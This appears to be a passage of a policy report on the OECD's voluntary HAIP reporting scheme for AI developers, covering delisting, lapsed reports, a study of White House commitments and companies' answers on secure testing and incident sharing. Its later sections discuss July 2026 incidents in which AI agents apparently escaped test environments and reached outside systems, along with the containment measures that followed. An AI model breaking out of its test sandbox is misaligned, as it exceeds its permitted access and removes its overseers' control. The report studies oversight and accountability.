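| Checks | Eligibility, completeness and links, but not substance | No review or verification of content before publication |
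| Extra requests | Complementary submissions and non-public information | No mention |
| Delisting | Four grounds | No mention |
| Meaning of the HAIP Brand | Neither an endorsement nor a certificate | The same |

The change on renewal comes from the OECD's launch announcement (2026), which invites organisations to renew. Declining an invitation is hardly a breach, so the second ground for delisting looks weaker than before. The older rules were still on the OECD's website while it was piloting version 2.0. The OECD may intend to keep them, but neither the announcement nor the disclaimer makes this clear.

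The OECD's list of reports, as of 30 November 2026, suggests that the annual deadline was never strict. By the end of May 2026, when version 2.0 had just opened, 20 of the 25 reports from 2025 were more than a year old. Sixteen of the 25 organisations filed again (counting Google, whose name is missing from its entries), but only Hitachi and Infosys did so within a year of their first report. The other 14, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, took at least thirteen months.

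This is excusable, because the OECD was rewriting the form and it would have made little sense to demand a second report in the old format.

That excuse is weaker for the nine organisations with no 2026 report under the same name: ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake, an American research and education service. TELUS did file again, and its report may cover TELUS Digital. All nine were past the twelve months by the end of November. The OECD still lists their 2025 reports alongside the other reports, with the original dates and no note that they have lapsed.

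The list shows no evidence that the OECD has delisted anyone. But it covers reports, not holders of the HAIP Brand, so it does not show whether the nine have lost the brand.

### How a voluntary report could still change conduct

The first effect is likely to come before a company submits anything. According to the OECD's disclaimer, an organisation that files under version 2.0 confirms that it has obtained all necessary internal authorisations. If Larkfield wants to write that its filter works, somebody has to approve the sentence, which gives an engineer who has seen the filter fail a chance to object. The OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* records that several participants in the first round found their internal coordination had improved, but this does not show that any of them changed a test or delayed a release.

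Customers can use the reports to compare suppliers, and they can also write the answers into contracts. A bank buying a chatbot, for example, could copy the developer's answer on incidents into its contract, which would make a voluntary statement enforceable. Buyers have good reason to do this because the OECD warns them in its disclaimer not to treat a listing as a certificate. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues proposed that governments count good reports in a company's favour when buying AI, which suggests that public buyers were not already doing so routinely.

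Reputation can matter if outsiders can turn the reports into something newsworthy. Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored technology and telecoms companies since 2015 on how they respect users' rights, offers some evidence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* describes Kogen's 2024 study of the Ranking Digital Rights index, which drew on internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others. Kogen found that the index gave social movements clear information to use in campaigns. However, the index scores companies, and participants in the OECD's first round objected to scoring.

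A false report could also expose a company to legal action. Many countries have laws against misleading customers or investors, and a voluntary document is not automatically exempt. In California, a large frontier developer that lied to the OECD about its safeguards against biological weapons might break SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. A court would have to decide whether it had. The attestation helps the company because it covers only what the organisation knew at the time. A vague answer carries much less legal risk than a specific one, and less risk of delisting too.

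The OECD promotes use by governments more than any other route. In a post on its website, it says the framework helps establish standardised information that "governments, developers, and deployers can all rely on". This claim is in tension with the OECD's refusal to verify the reports.

In February 2026 the OECD co-hosted an event in New Delhi with Japan's communications ministry and two companies that file reports, Infosys and Microsoft. They discussed how voluntary frameworks such as common reporting could support national policy, for example by helping governments learn faster. The OECD's description of the event does not mention any guideline, regulator or public purchase that depends on a report, so it is evidence of interest in using the reports but not of reliance on them.

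The OECD's own analysis is the easiest official use of the reports to document. In July 2025, the OECD wrote that all participants reported several layers of protection, such as secure testing environments. It attributed the claim to the participants, but a policymaker skimming the summary could take it for an established fact.

### How companies did on their White House promises

The closest evidence on whether companies keep promises of this kind is their record on the White House commitments, from which the G7 took much of the Code's wording. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

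The researchers made 480 judgements using 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside red-teamers. For each judgement, they looked for documents the company had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreeing on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), while Apple came last with 13.3%. Scores also varied a great deal between commitments:

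- Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no such models got the points automatically.
- On rewards for outsiders who report flaws, they averaged 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero.
- On protecting model weights, they averaged 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The study also gives this average as 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no full marks it cannot exceed about 21%.)

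These numbers measure what companies disclosed, which may look better or worse than what they did. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

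The scores also don't show that signing changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%, though both groups had more than 15 months to publish. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The same could be true of the OECD's questionnaire, since companies that already have practices to report are more likely to file.

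The study's main criticism is that the White House created no way to monitor the promises. It recommends that companies publish a report on what they did about each commitment, for example six months after making them. The OECD's questionnaire comes fairly close to this, and one answer suggests it can bring out new information. The researchers found no public evidence by the end of 2024 that OpenAI had a programme to detect insider threats. In version 1.0 of the questionnaire, the OECD asked directly about such programmes, and in April 2025 OpenAI replied that it had a dedicated team for this.

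OpenAI may have had the team all along, or announced it elsewhere in the meantime. Still, this is a small example of a company publicly answering a direct question about something that a search of its documents had missed. The researchers also wanted disclosures that outsiders could verify, which the OECD's scheme does not provide for.

### Secure testing before the July 2026 incidents

The incidents of July 2026 are a good test of the reports because version 1.0 included a question about testing in secure environments and several about sharing information on incidents, and both companies had answered them in April 2025.

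OpenAI wrote that it tested in environments that "meet high security standards", particularly for unreleased models, sensitive data, and red-team exercises that might otherwise leak. It listed access restricted to authorised users, audit logs and security monitoring. These measures mainly control which people can enter a test environment and record what happens there. OpenAI did not explain in this answer how it stopped a model from reaching outside the environment. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI said it monitored advanced agents in real time to "track and enforce safe behavior", and it listed network isolation among its published measures for securing AI infrastructure.

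Anthropic gave only a link, to a section of its Transparency Hub called "Security During External Testing".

It is hard to tell whether either company acted out of line with its submission. A critic could say that a test environment did not meet high security standards if a model used it to reach somebody else's systems. OpenAI could reply that it had described its normal precautions without promising that they would never fail, and that the standards it mentioned were its own internal ones. The OECD would have trouble settling this dispute because OpenAI never said what the standards were. Anthropic's answer is even harder to test because it is a link to a page that Anthropic can edit.

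If OpenAI had written that no model under test could connect to the internet, the incident would have shown that either the statement was false or the safeguard had failed, and an outsider could have asked which.

### What the companies had said about sharing incidents

In 2025 OpenAI reported that it logged significant incidents, looked for their root causes and shared information about them "when appropriate". It mentioned public posts for incidents with a broader impact. Anthropic again linked to its hub, but added that it had signed an information-sharing agreement as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The agreement covers threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities specific to frontier AI.

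The public disclosures in July were consistent with these answers, but the reports can't be credited for them, because neither company had promised the OECD to disclose a particular kind of incident or to disclose one by a particular time. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at either company, and it said the details of how the forum's agreement works were unclear. OpenAI did tell the institute that it had formal response plans and could quickly withdraw a model, as it had done with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

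Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice make a firmer promise. According to the institute, they report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

### What changed after July

OpenAI made changes that bear directly on its 2025 answer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was tightening test isolation, network access and permissions, and rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* adds that OpenAI wanted to ensure that a breach of one part of a test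 environment would not be enough to let a system out. The press coverage links these steps to the incident and to the growing cyber abilities of OpenAI's models, not to the OECD's questionnaire.

The OECD lists Anthropic's second report under the second quarter of 2026, before the July disclosures, and OpenAI's second report under the third quarter. The list does not show whether either report mentions the incidents or gives a new account of secure testing.

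Version 2.0 at least has better questions on the subject. The OECD published the form in May, before the disclosures. Question 8 has boxes for isolating test environments, cutting a test off from outside networks, limiting its internet access to a list of permitted sites, and switching off or simulating a model's most powerful abilities during a test. An honest respondent without these measures would have to leave the boxes empty or describe its approach in general terms under "other".

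A ticked box shows only that a measure exists, and the measure may not work. For example, a company could try to cut its test environment off from the internet, get the settings wrong, and tick the box in good faith.

The OECD asks about procedures for handling incidents, but not about incidents that have occurred. Respondents describe how incident reports lead to corrective action, with whom they share information, and how they keep records. They may also say when an incident must go to senior leaders or outside parties. OpenAI could answer all of this truthfully without mentioning the July incident. Leaving it out would be much harder if the OECD also asked whether the organisation had a serious incident in the past year and what it changed afterwards.

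It is unclear whether the OECD raised the matter with either company. Under the older rules it could have asked for supporting information and kept the reply private, so outsiders might not know. On 30 November the OECD still listed both companies' 2025 reports, with their original answers on testing.

State officials may be better able than the OECD to hold OpenAI to its commitments. When the company changed its corporate structure, attorneys general secured commitments from it about safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, argues that these cover the choices OpenAI faced after the incident, including how soon to resume training and evaluating the same models after a partial fix. If the group is right, a public official can ask OpenAI whether it kept them, but no one has that role for the reports filed with the OECD.
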